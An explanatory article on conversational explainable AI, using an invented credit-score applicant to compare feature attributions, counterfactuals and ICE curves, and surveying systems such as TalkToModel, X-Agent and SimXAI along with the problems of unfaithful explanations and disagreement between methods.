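# Mediator agents that explain AI predictions in dialogue with users

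## What a mediator is and what it explains

A mediator is a program that explains to a person why an AI model gave a particular output. It computes several candidate explanations, discusses them with the person over a number of turns, and keeps an estimate of what the person has understood. Mediators are needed because many of the models that lenders, hospitals and websites use are neural networks. Anyone with access can read a network's internal numbers, but those numbers don't give a reason that a patient or a borrower could follow. Most researchers call the field conversational explainable AI. *Mediators* (Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller, 2022) introduced the shorter name "mediator".

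### The parties and the loop

The explained model makes the prediction, the explainee is the person who receives the explanation, and the mediator is a separate program that can query the model but played no part in the prediction. Because it is separate, the mediator can be wrong about the model it explains.

Feldhus and colleagues lay out the exchange as a loop of six steps:

1. The explainee gives the model an input.
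2. The model returns a prediction.
3. The mediator generates explanations of that prediction.
4. The mediator holds a dialogue with the explainee about them.
5. The explainee acts on what the mediator has explained and asks follow-up questions. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the explainee is satisfied.
6. The dialogue goes back to the model as corrective feedback, from which the model can improve.

This was a position paper with no built system or experiments, so the loop is a design without evidence that it works. The design is for language models, and the paper works through one task, in which a model labels film reviews as positive or negative. The sample review praises "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", and the model labels it positive. If the explainee asks which words mattered most, the mediator names "best" and "unpredictable". If the explainee asks what would change the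 prediction, the mediator reports that replacing "best" with "finest" flips the label to negative. The explainee can also ask for a reason in ordinary language, and a text generator answers, "Unpredictable comedies are funny."

The sixth step is the least certain to work. Feldhus and colleagues warn that retraining a model on users' feedback is expensive, may spoil the conversation, and may make the model worse when the user is wrong. They would ignore bare complaints such as "The model made a mistake." Lending adds a further difficulty, because the person giving the feedback wants a higher score. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, had already pointed out that a malicious user could question an interactive explainer to learn how to game the model.

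### Three explanations of one credit score

Feldhus and colleagues expect the same structure to suit other kinds of model, and a credit decision makes it easier to see what an explainee might want. In this example, an invented applicant asks a bank for a higher credit limit. The bank's model takes six facts about the applicant and returns a score out of 100. The applicant gets 31 and wants 50. The scenario is based on *Explanation Navigator*, in which Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a small neural network on a public credit dataset and showed lay people its explanations for one applicant with that score. Apart from the 31 and the 50, the applicant's figures here are invented.

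Write *f* for the model and *x* for the applicant's record, so that *f*(*x*) = 31.

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. For the applicant, the list might include −14 for the number of open loans, −8 for the share of available credit in use, and 0 for the on-time payment rate. SHAP is a widely used method for computing such numbers. The list shows the applicant which facts weighed most in the 31 and which way each one pushed. It does not show what happens when a fact changes. The −14 is for the applicant's current five loans, and nobody can tell from it whether four loans would score better or worse.

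A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would change the prediction. It gives another record *x*′, as close to *x* as the search can find, for which *f*(*x*′) reaches 50. Here the applicant might need to have three loans instead of five and also use half of the available credit instead of 80 per cent. This shows how to reach 50, but it is a poor guide to what caused the score of 31. A feature can strongly affect the present score and still be absent from the counterfactual, because changing it was not the shortest way to 50.

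An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots the model's output as one feature varies over its range and the rest of the record stays fixed. The applicant's curve for loans might rise from 31 at five loans to 42 at three and 43 at two, then fall to 36 at none. The curve gives the answer to "what if I had fewer loans?" for every number of loans. Here it also shows that closing loans alone will not raise the output to 50.

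The questions that an explanation can validly answer make up its scope. Xuan and colleagues tested four questions against the three types, and no single type covers them all:

| The applicant's question | Feature attribution | Counterfactual explanation | ICE curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on my 31? | yes | no | no |
| Did my present value on this feature help or hurt? | yes | no | no |
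| If this value went up and the rest stayed the same, would the score rise or fall? | no | no | yes |
| What could I change to get 50? | no | yes | yes |

The last "yes" for ICE curves needs a qualification. If one curve crosses 50, the applicant can read the answer off it. Otherwise, the applicant has to add up the gains from several curves, which all nine people Xuan and colleagues interviewed were ready to do. The sum is right only if the features do not interact inside the model. Suppose three loans add 11 points on one curve and lower credit use adds 6 on another. Adding both gains to the applicant's score gives 48, but the model returns 50 when it scores the two changes together.

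All three are facts about the model, not advice. Sokol and Flach caution that such counterfactuals do not come from a causal model of the world. For example, paying off two loans may also drain the applicant's savings or shorten the credit history on file, and the bank will score the whole new record.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the applicant pastes the record into a general chatbot and asks why the score is so low. The chatbot replies that the applicant has missed several payments, which lenders take as a sign of risk. But the attribution for the on-time payment rate was 0, and the score stays at 31 if the bank sets that entry to a perfect record and runs the model again. Such a credit model would be odd but possible, because training can leave a feature unused when another carries nearly the same information. Most people would accept the chatbot's explanation, since the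 applicant did miss payments and the reasoning is familiar. An applicant who believes it may spend a year paying on time and score 31 again.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. The chatbot's reply is plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst combination when the stakes are legal. For example, a judge might read a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

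They think explanations from a text generator trained on human-written ones are not guaranteed to be faithful, because the training rewards text that resembles what a person would say. "Unpredictable comedies are funny" is an example of such text. Feldhus and colleagues agree and warn that such text alone may cause unwarranted trust, which is one reason they want a mediator to use attributions and counterfactuals as well.

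The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness also limits how anyone can test an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation is good measures only its plausibility, since anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and need no explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve users' results. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, trust the model at the right moments and do better with it, although every highlight would misstate what the model relied on. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore counts usefulness, called "utility", as a third quality alongside plausibility and faithfulness.

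An explanation simplifies the computation behind a prediction and leaves some of it out, so no explanation is likely to be completely faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for measuring how faithful an explanation is, rather than judging it either faithful or unfaithful.

### The case against the fixed chart

Most explanations of AI predictions are static charts, text or dashboards, with no dialogue. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, compare static and conversational explanations using a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted. A bar in a chart might be labelled "prior admissions = +0.78". In conversation, the same finding could be expressed as a sentence about the patient's past hospital visits, and the patient could ask about it.

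One argument for the change is that people have many different questions. The applicant alone has four, and no single type of explanation answers them all. Other people have other questions, and Sokol and Flach observe that a medical student and a patient need very different explanations of the same disease. This is a good argument against a single chart, but a weaker one against a dashboard, which can show all three types of explanation side by side. Against a dashboard, advocates of dialogue have to argue that people will not know which panel to read for which question.

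However, users can attend to only so much of a dashboard. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of more than 250 social science publications, describes an experiment in which people predicted a student's grades from the hours he studied each week. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made their predictions less extreme. The effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts had been drawn at random, so they had apparently assumed that whatever the experimenters told them was relevant. A dashboard with six attributions, a counterfactual and six curves could similarly weaken the effect of the one fact the applicant needs. Feldhus and colleagues propose that the mediator give one small, "atomic" explanation at each turn and let the user ask for more.

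Some evidence favours fuller explanations. Miller also reports a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which people received explanations of a music recommender's choices, some fuller and more accurate than others. The full and accurate explanations produced the best understanding of the recommender but took more effort. A mediator that speaks in short turns can match that understanding only if users ask for what it left out, and users who do not know what is missing may not ask.

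Miller's own argument is about how people explain things to one another. He follows the psychologist Denis Hilton in dividing explanation into two stages, finding the cause of an event and then conveying it to somebody. The second stage is a conversation and follows the rules of one, such as saying only what is relevant and no more than the listener needs. In one experiment Miller cites, participants read a police report about a school fight and then explained the assault to a partner. They chose different causes depending on whether the partner already knew about the attacker or about the circumstances of the fight. The designer of a chart cannot choose causes in this way because they do not know who will read it, but a mediator could if its estimate of the explainee's knowledge is good enough.

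Miller's argument supports interactive explanation, of which typed dialogue is one form, though readers sometimes take him to be recommending chatbots. He says explicitly that the exchange need not be verbal, and that someone could ask a question by clicking on part of an image and receive a picture in reply. His argument is based on how people explain things to each other, and whether it helps for a program to imitate them is an empirical question.

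Dialogue also carries its own risk, because the memory that lets a mediator fit its explanation to the user can make the explanation more plausible without making it more faithful. In a scenario from Mathur and Desai, a man planning a weekend trip tells a travel assistant that he has a child with him and likes the outdoors. When he asks why the assistant recommended a certain destination, it cites those two remarks. He cannot tell whether they shaped the recommendation or the assistant assembled them into a reason afterwards. Each turn of a conversation gives the mediator more material for an explanation that sounds right to that user.

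### What practitioners said they wanted

For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) held half-hour interviews with 26 practitioners. Fourteen were doctors who also did research and used explanations to understand models that diagnose disease. The other twelve were policy researchers who studied models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME in their work. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, but none understood the inner workings of any other method.

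All the interviewees valued getting some understanding of the model from their tools, and 21 liked seeing which features pushed a prediction up or down. But 25 disliked being unable to hold a conversation with the explanation, and 24 disliked being unable to ask follow-up questions. When the interviewers asked what else explanations should offer, 24 suggested interactive dialogue themselves, and 25 wanted it in the end. Many pictured the model as a colleague they could ask to explain a diagnosis or a risk assessment.

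Twenty-four of them wanted such a system to spare them from learning and writing commands, 23 wanted it to remember the conversation so far, and 21 wanted answers in real time. Only 17 wanted it to decide which explanation method to run. This was the least popular item on the list, though it comes closest to the mediator's main job. Twenty-four also wanted the system to describe how accurate its explanations are. One interviewee complained of having no idea how correct an explanation was and of constantly worrying about relying on a wrong one.

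These figures establish a demand among experts, but they cannot establish that dialogue would help, because the interviewees were describing a system they had not used. People may enjoy a conversation and still leave with the misunderstanding they brought, so their understanding needs to be tested after a dialogue and after a static display. Dialogue also would not meet the demand for accuracy, because it does not make an attribution more accurate, and by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, users could not tell from the conversation whether the attribution was accurate. The interviewees were also professionals who already ran explanation software as part of their work, whereas the applicant with a score of 31 has no training, one decision to understand and a strong interest in changing it.

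### From expert systems to the 2022 blueprint

The idea predates the neural networks that now motivate it. Miller traces it to work on expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, whose designers gave much attention to explanation more than three decades ago. An early program, BLAH, explained things in increments and kept a simple record of what its user knew. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, from 1991, planned what to say separately from how to organise the conversation, and it asked users questions to update its model of their knowledge and expertise. Moore and Paris's 1993 program modelled the effect of each utterance on the listener so that it could recover from a misunderstanding. Miller notes that these last two programs applied more to tutoring and advice than to AI that explains itself, and that Cawsey evaluated EDGE anecdotally, with a handful of people.

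Sokol and Flach brought the idea to machine learning with Glass-Box, which explained credit decisions by voice or typed chat. Users picked one of ten fictional people by scanning a printed card, then changed that person's details aloud. If they asked "Why?", Glass-Box gave the shortest counterfactual. Users could also name a feature and ask "Why despite?" for a counterfactual that left it out, or "Why given?" for one that used it. They could ask "What if?" to propose a change and hear the model's new decision. They could also ask whether the decision was fair, and Glass-Box reported unfair treatment if it found a counterfactual that changed a protected attribute such as age or gender.

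Glass-Box avoided the problem of faithfulness by explaining a decision tree, which makes predictions through a branching series of yes-or-no tests. The program read its counterfactuals directly off the branches, so they were always true of the model. Sokol and Flach showed it to researchers at an AI conference in 2018 and to pupils and other visitors at a public festival. They drew design lessons from the feedback but did not measure what anyone had understood.

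Feldhus and colleagues adopted this work's idea of a modular conversational system and extended it to language models, which have no branches from which to read an explanation. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) still described practical development of such systems as being at an early stage, with few methods available. By 2026, Xuan and colleagues had built a system in which a large language model handles the conversation but not the calculations. The language model interprets the applicant's question and selects from a fixed set of explanation methods, and ordinary code then runs the chosen method on the credit model.

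## Producing candidate explanations and choosing among them

To explain the score of 31, a mediator runs the credit model many times on altered versions of the applicant's record and summarises the results. Attributions, counterfactuals and ICE curves differ in how they alter the record and how they summarise the resulting scores. Each also depends on choices the applicant never sees, such as what counts as a typical income, and different choices can produce different explanations of the same score.

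### Dividing the score among the features

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features and the result is the prediction. Let *n* be the number of features. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when the features in the set *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have reference values, such as those of a typical customer. The attribution for feature *i* is

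φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The difference on the right is the change in the output when feature *i* switches to the applicant's value. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. An attribution is therefore the average change that a feature makes, taken over every order in which the features could switch.

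For a calculation short enough to do by hand, suppose the bank has a smaller model with only two features, income and payment record. Unlike the six-feature model, this one does use the payment record. The mediator runs it four times:

| Features at the applicant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 50 |
| income only | 40 |
| payment record only | 45 |
| both | 31 |

Two features can be switched in two orders, and each order gets a weight of one half. Switching income lowers the score from 50 to 40 if it goes first and from 45 to 31 if it goes second, so its attribution is ½(−10) + ½(−14) = −12. Switching the payment record lowers the score from 50 to 45 if it goes first and from 40 to 31 if it goes second, so its attribution is ½(−5) + ½(−9) = −7. The two attributions add up to −19, the total change in the score from 50 to 31.

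Switching only one feature would lower the score by 10 points, and switching only the other would lower it by 5, for a total of 15. The score drops by another 4 points only when both values are poor, and the Shapley value splits those 4 points equally between the two features.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) require that the feature attributions and a baseline value sum exactly to the model's output, which they call "local accuracy". They also require that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero, and that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They prove that, among methods that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet all three conditions.

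The proof assumes that someone has already defined what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models cannot run on a record with blanks, so the program has to fill them in. The two-feature example uses a single reference value. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the model's expected output given the features present, and simplify the calculation by assuming that the features are independent.

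That simplification can change the explanation an applicant receives. In the six-feature model, changing the on-time payment rate does not affect the score. If the program treats the features as independent, the payment rate gets an attribution of 0. If the program instead accounts for the fact that customers with poor payment rates are more likely to use most of their available credit, a poor payment rate lowers the expected score and gets a negative attribution. *GRANITE* (2026) calls these versions marginal and conditional SHAP, and notes that only the conditional one reflects such dependence between features. An applicant deciding whether to spend a year paying on time needs the marginal version, because the conditional one gives weight to a feature that the model does not use.

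The number of sets also grows quickly with the number of features, from 64 for six features to more than a million for twenty. KernelSHAP therefore runs the model on a sample of sets and estimates the attributions by fitting a weighted linear regression. LIME also fits a linear model to the explained model's outputs on altered records, giving more weight to records close to the applicant's. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's designers chose its weights by rule of thumb, so its attributions generally differ from Shapley values.

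Both programs sample at random, so running either one again on the same record gives slightly different attributions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures this variation by explaining the same 120 cases with several random seeds, which gives a "noise floor" for each method. A mediator needs to know the noise floor before it tells the applicant that one feature mattered more than another, because a small gap might reverse on the next run.

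### Searching for a counterfactual and drawing a curve

A counterfactual search looks for a record *x*′ that is close to the applicant's record *x* and gets the target output *y*′, which is 50 here. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) puts both aims into one quantity to minimise:

λ ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the new score misses the target, and *d* measures how far the new record is from the old one. The program solves for *x*′, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to 50.

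The recommended distance divides the absolute change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies among customers, then adds up the results. Variation is measured by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. If this deviation is one loan for the number of loans and 15 percentage points for the share of credit in use, going from five loans to three and from 80 to 50 per cent of credit in use gives a distance of 2/1 + 30/15 = 4. Adding up absolute changes favours records that differ in only a few features, which are easier to explain. The distance doesn't measure effort, so the applicant might find a "farther" record much easier to reach.

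The choice of distance can determine which feature an explanation emphasizes. The same paper trains a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and searches for changes that would bring a student up to the average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With a plain squared distance, the search raised the grade average to an impossible 8.4 and the exam score only to 20.6. With a distance adjusted for how much each feature varies, it raised the grade average only to 2.9 and the exam score to 34.1.

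Starting the search from different random points can also produce several counterfactuals. The paper recommends offering more than one, because a single counterfactual may depend on something the person cannot change.

An ICE curve needs no search. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, divide a record into the feature of interest and everything else, which they hold fixed. Writing *x*₍rest₎ for the applicant's other five entries, the curve for loans is

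ICE(z) = f(z, x₍rest₎)

for every number of loans *z*. Each point is one run of the model, so the curve contains no sampling error. It may still pass through combinations that hardly any real customer has, where the model's output is less trustworthy.

Averaging the curves of many people gives a partial dependence plot, which can hide how a feature affects one person's prediction. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data in which a feature raised the outcome for about half of the cases and lowered it equally steeply for the rest. The average curve was nearly flat, although almost none of the individual curves were. A mediator that used the bank's average curve could therefore tell the applicant that loans hardly matter when they strongly affect this applicant's prediction.

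Comparing curves also shows whether the applicant can add up gains from separate changes. If loans do not interact with the other features, applicants' loan curves differ only in height. In the earlier example, the separate gains added up to a score of 48, but the model returned 50 for both changes together. The mediator could have spotted this by redrawing the loan curve with credit use at 50 per cent. That curve rises from 37 to 50 as the number of loans falls from five to three, a gain of 13 rather than 11.

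### Five answers about one film review

A mediator that can run several methods has a pool of explanations for every prediction. Feldhus and colleagues show what such a pool might contain for their positive film review:

| Type of explanation | The user's question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which words mattered most? | "Best" and "unpredictable". |
| Adversarial example | What would break the prediction? | Changing "best" to "finest" makes it negative. |
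| Influential example | Which training examples influenced it? | Another positive review, of a "delightfully unpredictable, hilarious comedy". |
| Counterfactual | What would be a valid opposite? | The same review with "worst" and "predictable". |
| Generated rationale | What would an explanation in ordinary language be? | Unpredictable comedies are funny. |

All five answers could be given about the same prediction, but they leave different impressions. After seeing the attribution, a user might reasonably think the model responds to praise. The adversarial example is evidence against that, because the label flips even though "finest" is also praise. Feldhus and colleagues suggest using attributions and rationales to help users form a hypothesis about the model, then counterfactuals and adversarial examples to check it.

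Much the same search produces both adversarial examples and counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* describes adversarial examples as counterfactuals, but says that a useful counterfactual must also be a possible case. In the film review, replacing "best" with "worst" makes the review negative, so a user who wants to know what the model classifies as a bad review needs this example. Replacing "best" with "finest" also changes the prediction, although the review is still positive. This exposes a fault in the model, which is what a developer looking for errors needs.

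The mediator has to choose a type of explanation that suits the question and the best explanation of that type. It can look up the type in a fixed table. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2022), in *From Black Boxes to Conversations*, surveyed explanation methods and matched them to a bank of 73 questions that people ask about AI systems. Their X-Agent uses SHAP for "why" questions and a counterfactual program called DiCE for questions about how to get a different result. For some questions, including which rules the system uses, they found no method that met their criteria. The conversational layer handles the separate problem of recognising which question the user has asked.

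This kind of table does not show which of several attributions, counterfactuals or sentences is best. Researchers can rank counterfactuals by distance, and they have used human ratings for sentences.

### Filtering by human approval

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues had GPT-3, a 2020 language model, write five explanations for each answer. They then trained another model to choose among them. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions about everyday life and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-3 wrote one explanation by always taking the most likely next word and the other four by random sampling. Three crowdworkers judged whether each explanation was acceptable.

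All three crowdworkers accepted the most-likely-word explanation for 46.3 per cent of the everyday questions. Only 25.1 per cent of the sampled explanations won unanimous approval, but for 79.5 per cent of the questions at least one of the five candidates did. On the sentence task, the share rose from 31.5 to 51.2 per cent. Generating extra candidates therefore helps if something can pick out the good ones.

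The filter was a language model trained on the crowdworkers' verdicts. On everyday questions outside its training data, it picked a unanimously accepted explanation 59.9 per cent of the time. The rate was 52.0 per cent when picking the explanation to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability, and 30.6 per cent when picking at random. A perfect filter would have reached 82.0 per cent, because the other 18 per cent of questions had no unanimously accepted candidate.

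These figures measure plausibility, not faithfulness, because the crowdworkers saw the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but nothing about how GPT-3 worked. Wiegreffe and colleagues had also given GPT-3 the correct answer to explain, whether or not it would have chosen it. They found that GPT-3 could explain answers it had not predicted just as well as those it had, and they advised against using such explanations in real deployments.

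People's ratings, which a filter of this kind learns from, seem to depend in good part on how an explanation sounds. Approval correlated more strongly with grammar (0.31) than with factual accuracy (0.17), though both correlations were weak. A version of the filter given only the explanation, without the question or answer, still picked an accepted one 47.3 per cent of the time.

Suppose a language model writes five explanations of the applicant's score. One wrongly attributes the score to missed payments, as the chatbot did. In another, which is true, the five open loans lowered the score and the payment record made no difference. Crowdworkers would probably prefer the false explanation, and a filter trained on their ratings would then keep it and discard the true one.

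Generating more candidates can make this worse. If each candidate has a 20 per cent chance of being false and highly convincing, five independent candidates have a 67 per cent chance of including at least one that is. Readers would probably approve of explanations from newer language models more often than they did of GPT-3's, but better writing would not make the explanations faithful. It would be safer to test the candidates against the model being explained before anybody rates how they read. For example, running that model with a perfect payment record would rule out the explanation that attributes the prediction to missed payments.

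### Selecting by measured faithfulness

TalkToModel, a system that answers typed questions about models of tabular data, chooses its attributions by testing them on the model. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) reason that if an attribution has identified the most important features, disturbing those features should change the prediction a lot. The system computes five candidates, one from KernelSHAP and four from LIME with different settings for how local the linear model should be. It gives the user the highest-scoring candidate unless the user has asked for a particular method.

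The score starts from the *k* features that a candidate ranks highest. The program adds small random noise to those features, runs the model, and records how far the output moves. It does this 10,000 times and takes the average, which Slack and colleagues call the "fudge score":

Fudge(k) = average of | f(x) − f(x + noise on the top k features) |

The faithfulness score adds these averages together:

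Faith = Fudge(1) + Fudge(2) + … + Fudge(K)

where *K* is half the number of features, rounded down. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. For a feature with categories instead of numbers, the program replaces the value with a random one from the dataset 30 per cent of the time. If two candidates score within 0.01 of each other, the system prefers the one whose ranking changes less when the input changes slightly.

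For the applicant's six features, *K* is 3. Suppose KernelSHAP ranks loans first, credit use second and income third, and shows all three lowering the score. LIME ranks loans first, income second and credit use third, and shows income raising the score. The test disturbs the same feature for both candidates at *k* = 1 and the same three features at *k* = 3, so the comparison depends only on *k* = 2. If noise on loans and credit use moves the output by 0.05 on average (on a scale from 0 to 1), and noise on loans and income moves it by 0.03, KernelSHAP wins.

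Unlike human approval, this test depends on what the model does. But the formula uses only the order of the features, so the score doesn't reflect whether income helped or hurt the applicant. An attribution with every sign reversed would get the same score.

The noise is also small, which favours features that matter close to the applicant's present values. If the model takes off 12 points for any income below a threshold and the applicant is far below it, small changes in income have no effect. SHAP would still correctly report that income explains much of the gap between the applicant and a typical customer, but it would do worse on the test as a result.

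TalkToModel always selects one of its five candidate explanations, even when all five are poor. Slack and colleagues tested its language understanding and the system as a whole, so their experiments do not show how much this selection step contributes.

### How often attribution methods disagree

Choosing among candidate explanations matters because they often differ. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all ignored differences in the raw numbers, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. They worried about differences in which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down.

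Krishna and colleagues defined measures for these concerns. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires a feature to have the same position in both lists, and sign agreement requires it to push the prediction in the same direction. For the applicant's top three features, KernelSHAP and LIME score 3/3 on feature agreement, 2/3 on sign agreement and 1/3 on rank agreement. A mediator that checked only whether the same features appeared would report perfect agreement and miss the disagreement about income.

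They then compared six methods on four datasets. On a neural network trained to predict a criminal risk score from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a dataset closer to the applicant's case, which covered 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty features each. It was stronger still for news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same positions. Random sampling is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the results to stabilize.

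The methods sometimes agreed. When an image classifier's input was divided into large regions, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Some gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, also consistently agreed with each other.

Much of the disagreement comes from methods that answer slightly different questions. *GRANITE* names two sources, the treatment of features that interact and the treatment of features that are correlated. The two-feature credit model shows how interaction alone can produce three sets of numbers:

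| Calculation | Income | Payment record | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the reference record and switch one feature to the applicant's value | −10 | −5 | −15 |
| Shapley value | −12 | −7 | −19 |
| Start from the applicant's record and switch one feature back | −14 | −9 | −23 |

All the rows in this table are correct. The top row leaves out the 4 points that the features remove only together, the Shapley value splits them between the features, and the bottom row counts them twice. *GRANITE* describes PredDiff, another attribution method, as including the full interaction, as the bottom row does.

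*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement between two methods is informative only when both compute the same kind of quantity. Before treating a conflict as evidence that something is wrong, an analyst should check that the methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same features and handle absent features in the same way. This is good advice for a mediator too, since ordinary code can make these checks before the user sees anything, although they cannot determine which quantity the user wanted.

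### Choosing one, showing both or reporting the conflict

The simplest policy is to pick one method and keep to it. X-Agent's table does this with SHAP, and TalkToModel picks its method by running a test on each prediction. The user gets a short, definite answer but cannot know that another respectable method would have shown income affecting the decision in the opposite direction. Feldhus and colleagues would let users ask for LIME instead of SHAP, but they expect such requests from developers, not from lay people like the applicant, who has probably never heard of either method.

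Showing both explanations is more open, but it leaves the user to choose between them, and an applicant with no training is unlikely to choose better than researchers and practitioners do. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 of these specialists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. Almost as many were that one explanation matched their intuition, which is again a judgement of plausibility. Among the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

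A mediator could instead report where the methods agree and disagree. It might tell the applicant that both methods rank the number of loans first but conflict over income. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares LIME with two versions of SHAP, treats agreement between methods as a sign that a finding is not a product of one technique, and disagreement as a reason to look more closely before acting. However, agreement is stronger evidence when the methods are more independent. Four of TalkToModel's five candidates are versions of LIME, so a majority among them would add little to the evidence from LIME alone.

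*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a more radical approach, which is to train the explained model so that explanation methods agree, and lets the developer adjust how much they disagree. A bank could do this before releasing a model, but a mediator added afterwards could not. Agreement also would not prove that the explanations were faithful.

For the applicant, the mediator can often avoid the dispute by running the model again. If it raises the income entry and the score goes up, the applicant learns that a higher income would raise the score, whichever attribution is better. Rerunning the model this way doesn't settle whether the present income helped or hurt, because that depends on the income it is compared with. The mediator has to include that comparison in its answer, for example by saying that the applicant's income lowered the score compared with a typical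 customer's income.

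## Turning a user's question into a computation on the model

Suppose the applicant asks "What if my income were higher?" and then "And if it were 60,000?" Rerunning the credit model with a new income takes very little code, but that code needs four things: an operation (here, running the model on an altered record), a record to alter, a feature to change and a new value for it. If the model returns 35 when the applicant's income is 60,000 and the other five entries stay the same, the computation is

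f(x with income = 60,000) = 35

Neither question supplies all four things. The opening question names the feature and implies the operation and the record, but it gives no value, only "higher". The follow-up gives the value, and the rest has to come from the earlier conversation. "It" refers back to income (anaphora), and "and if" stands in for the whole earlier question (ellipsis).

The conversational layer fills these gaps. It is the part of a mediator that interprets questions, tracks the dialogue and words the replies. TalkToModel translates questions into a formal grammar. X-Agent and InterroLang match each question to a type from a list, where each type has blanks to fill. SimXAI, a system from 2026, uses tool calling, in which a language model selects a program function, fills in its arguments and uses the result.

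### What people ask about a model

All of these approaches depend on anticipating what users will ask. X-Agent uses a bank of 73 questions in ten categories, which Liao, Gruen and Miller published in 2020 and other systems have also used. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the bank draws on earlier literature, expert reviews and about 1,000 minutes of interviews with 20 practitioners in user experience and design. The interviewees designed products for other people, so the bank may miss questions that only someone in the applicant's position would think of.

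Nguyen and colleagues found that 50 of the 73 questions need no explanation method. Documentation can answer many of them, such as how much data the model learned from. A what-if question needs only another run of the model on the changed record. X-Agent answers some of the other 23 with Anchors, which finds conditions that keep a prediction the same however the other features change.

For SimXAI, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMXAI*, reduced the bank to 11 functions. Nine of them correspond to nine of the bank's categories:

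| Category | The applicant's version | SimXAI function |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did I get 31? | `get_local_explanation` |
| Why not | Why did I get 31 and not 50? | `explain_why_not` |
| How to be that | What would get me to 50? | `explain_how_to_be_that` |
| How to still be this | What could change without affecting my result? | `explain_how_to_still_be_this` |
| What if | What would I score with an income of 60,000? | `explain_what_if` |
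| How | What does the model rely on in general? | `get_global_explanation` |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | `get_model_performance` |
| Input | What data did the model learn from? | `get_data_information` |
| Output | What does a score out of 100 mean? | `get_output_information` |

Of the remaining two functions, one returns the prediction and the other returns a description of the model, including its training and limitations. The bank's tenth category is for other questions, such as how the system will improve over time, and has no function. Developers can add functions for questions the list does not cover.

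A short list of functions makes it easier to choose one, but much of the difficulty then lies in filling in the arguments. "What if my income were higher?" and "What if I closed two loans?" need the same function with different arguments. SimXAI's list gives `explain_what_if` only one argument, the record. A bank could give it separate arguments for the record, the feature and the new value, so that ordinary code can check that each is present.

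### TalkToModel's grammar

TalkToModel translates each question into a command that a program can run. Its grammar defines the operations and the arguments each one accepts. For example, `filter` selects records, `change` raises, lowers or sets a feature, and `predict` runs the model. Other operations compute attributions, find counterfactuals or look for patterns in the model's errors. A command can combine several operations, so users can ask about a group of people, change a feature and see the new predictions in a single step.

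Slack and colleagues made the commands resemble ordinary English because language models translate questions into such commands more accurately. A question about the three most important features for people older than 35 becomes "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". If the applicant were customer 12 and had asked about an income of 60,000 from the start, the command would be roughly "filter id 12 and change income set 60000 and predict".

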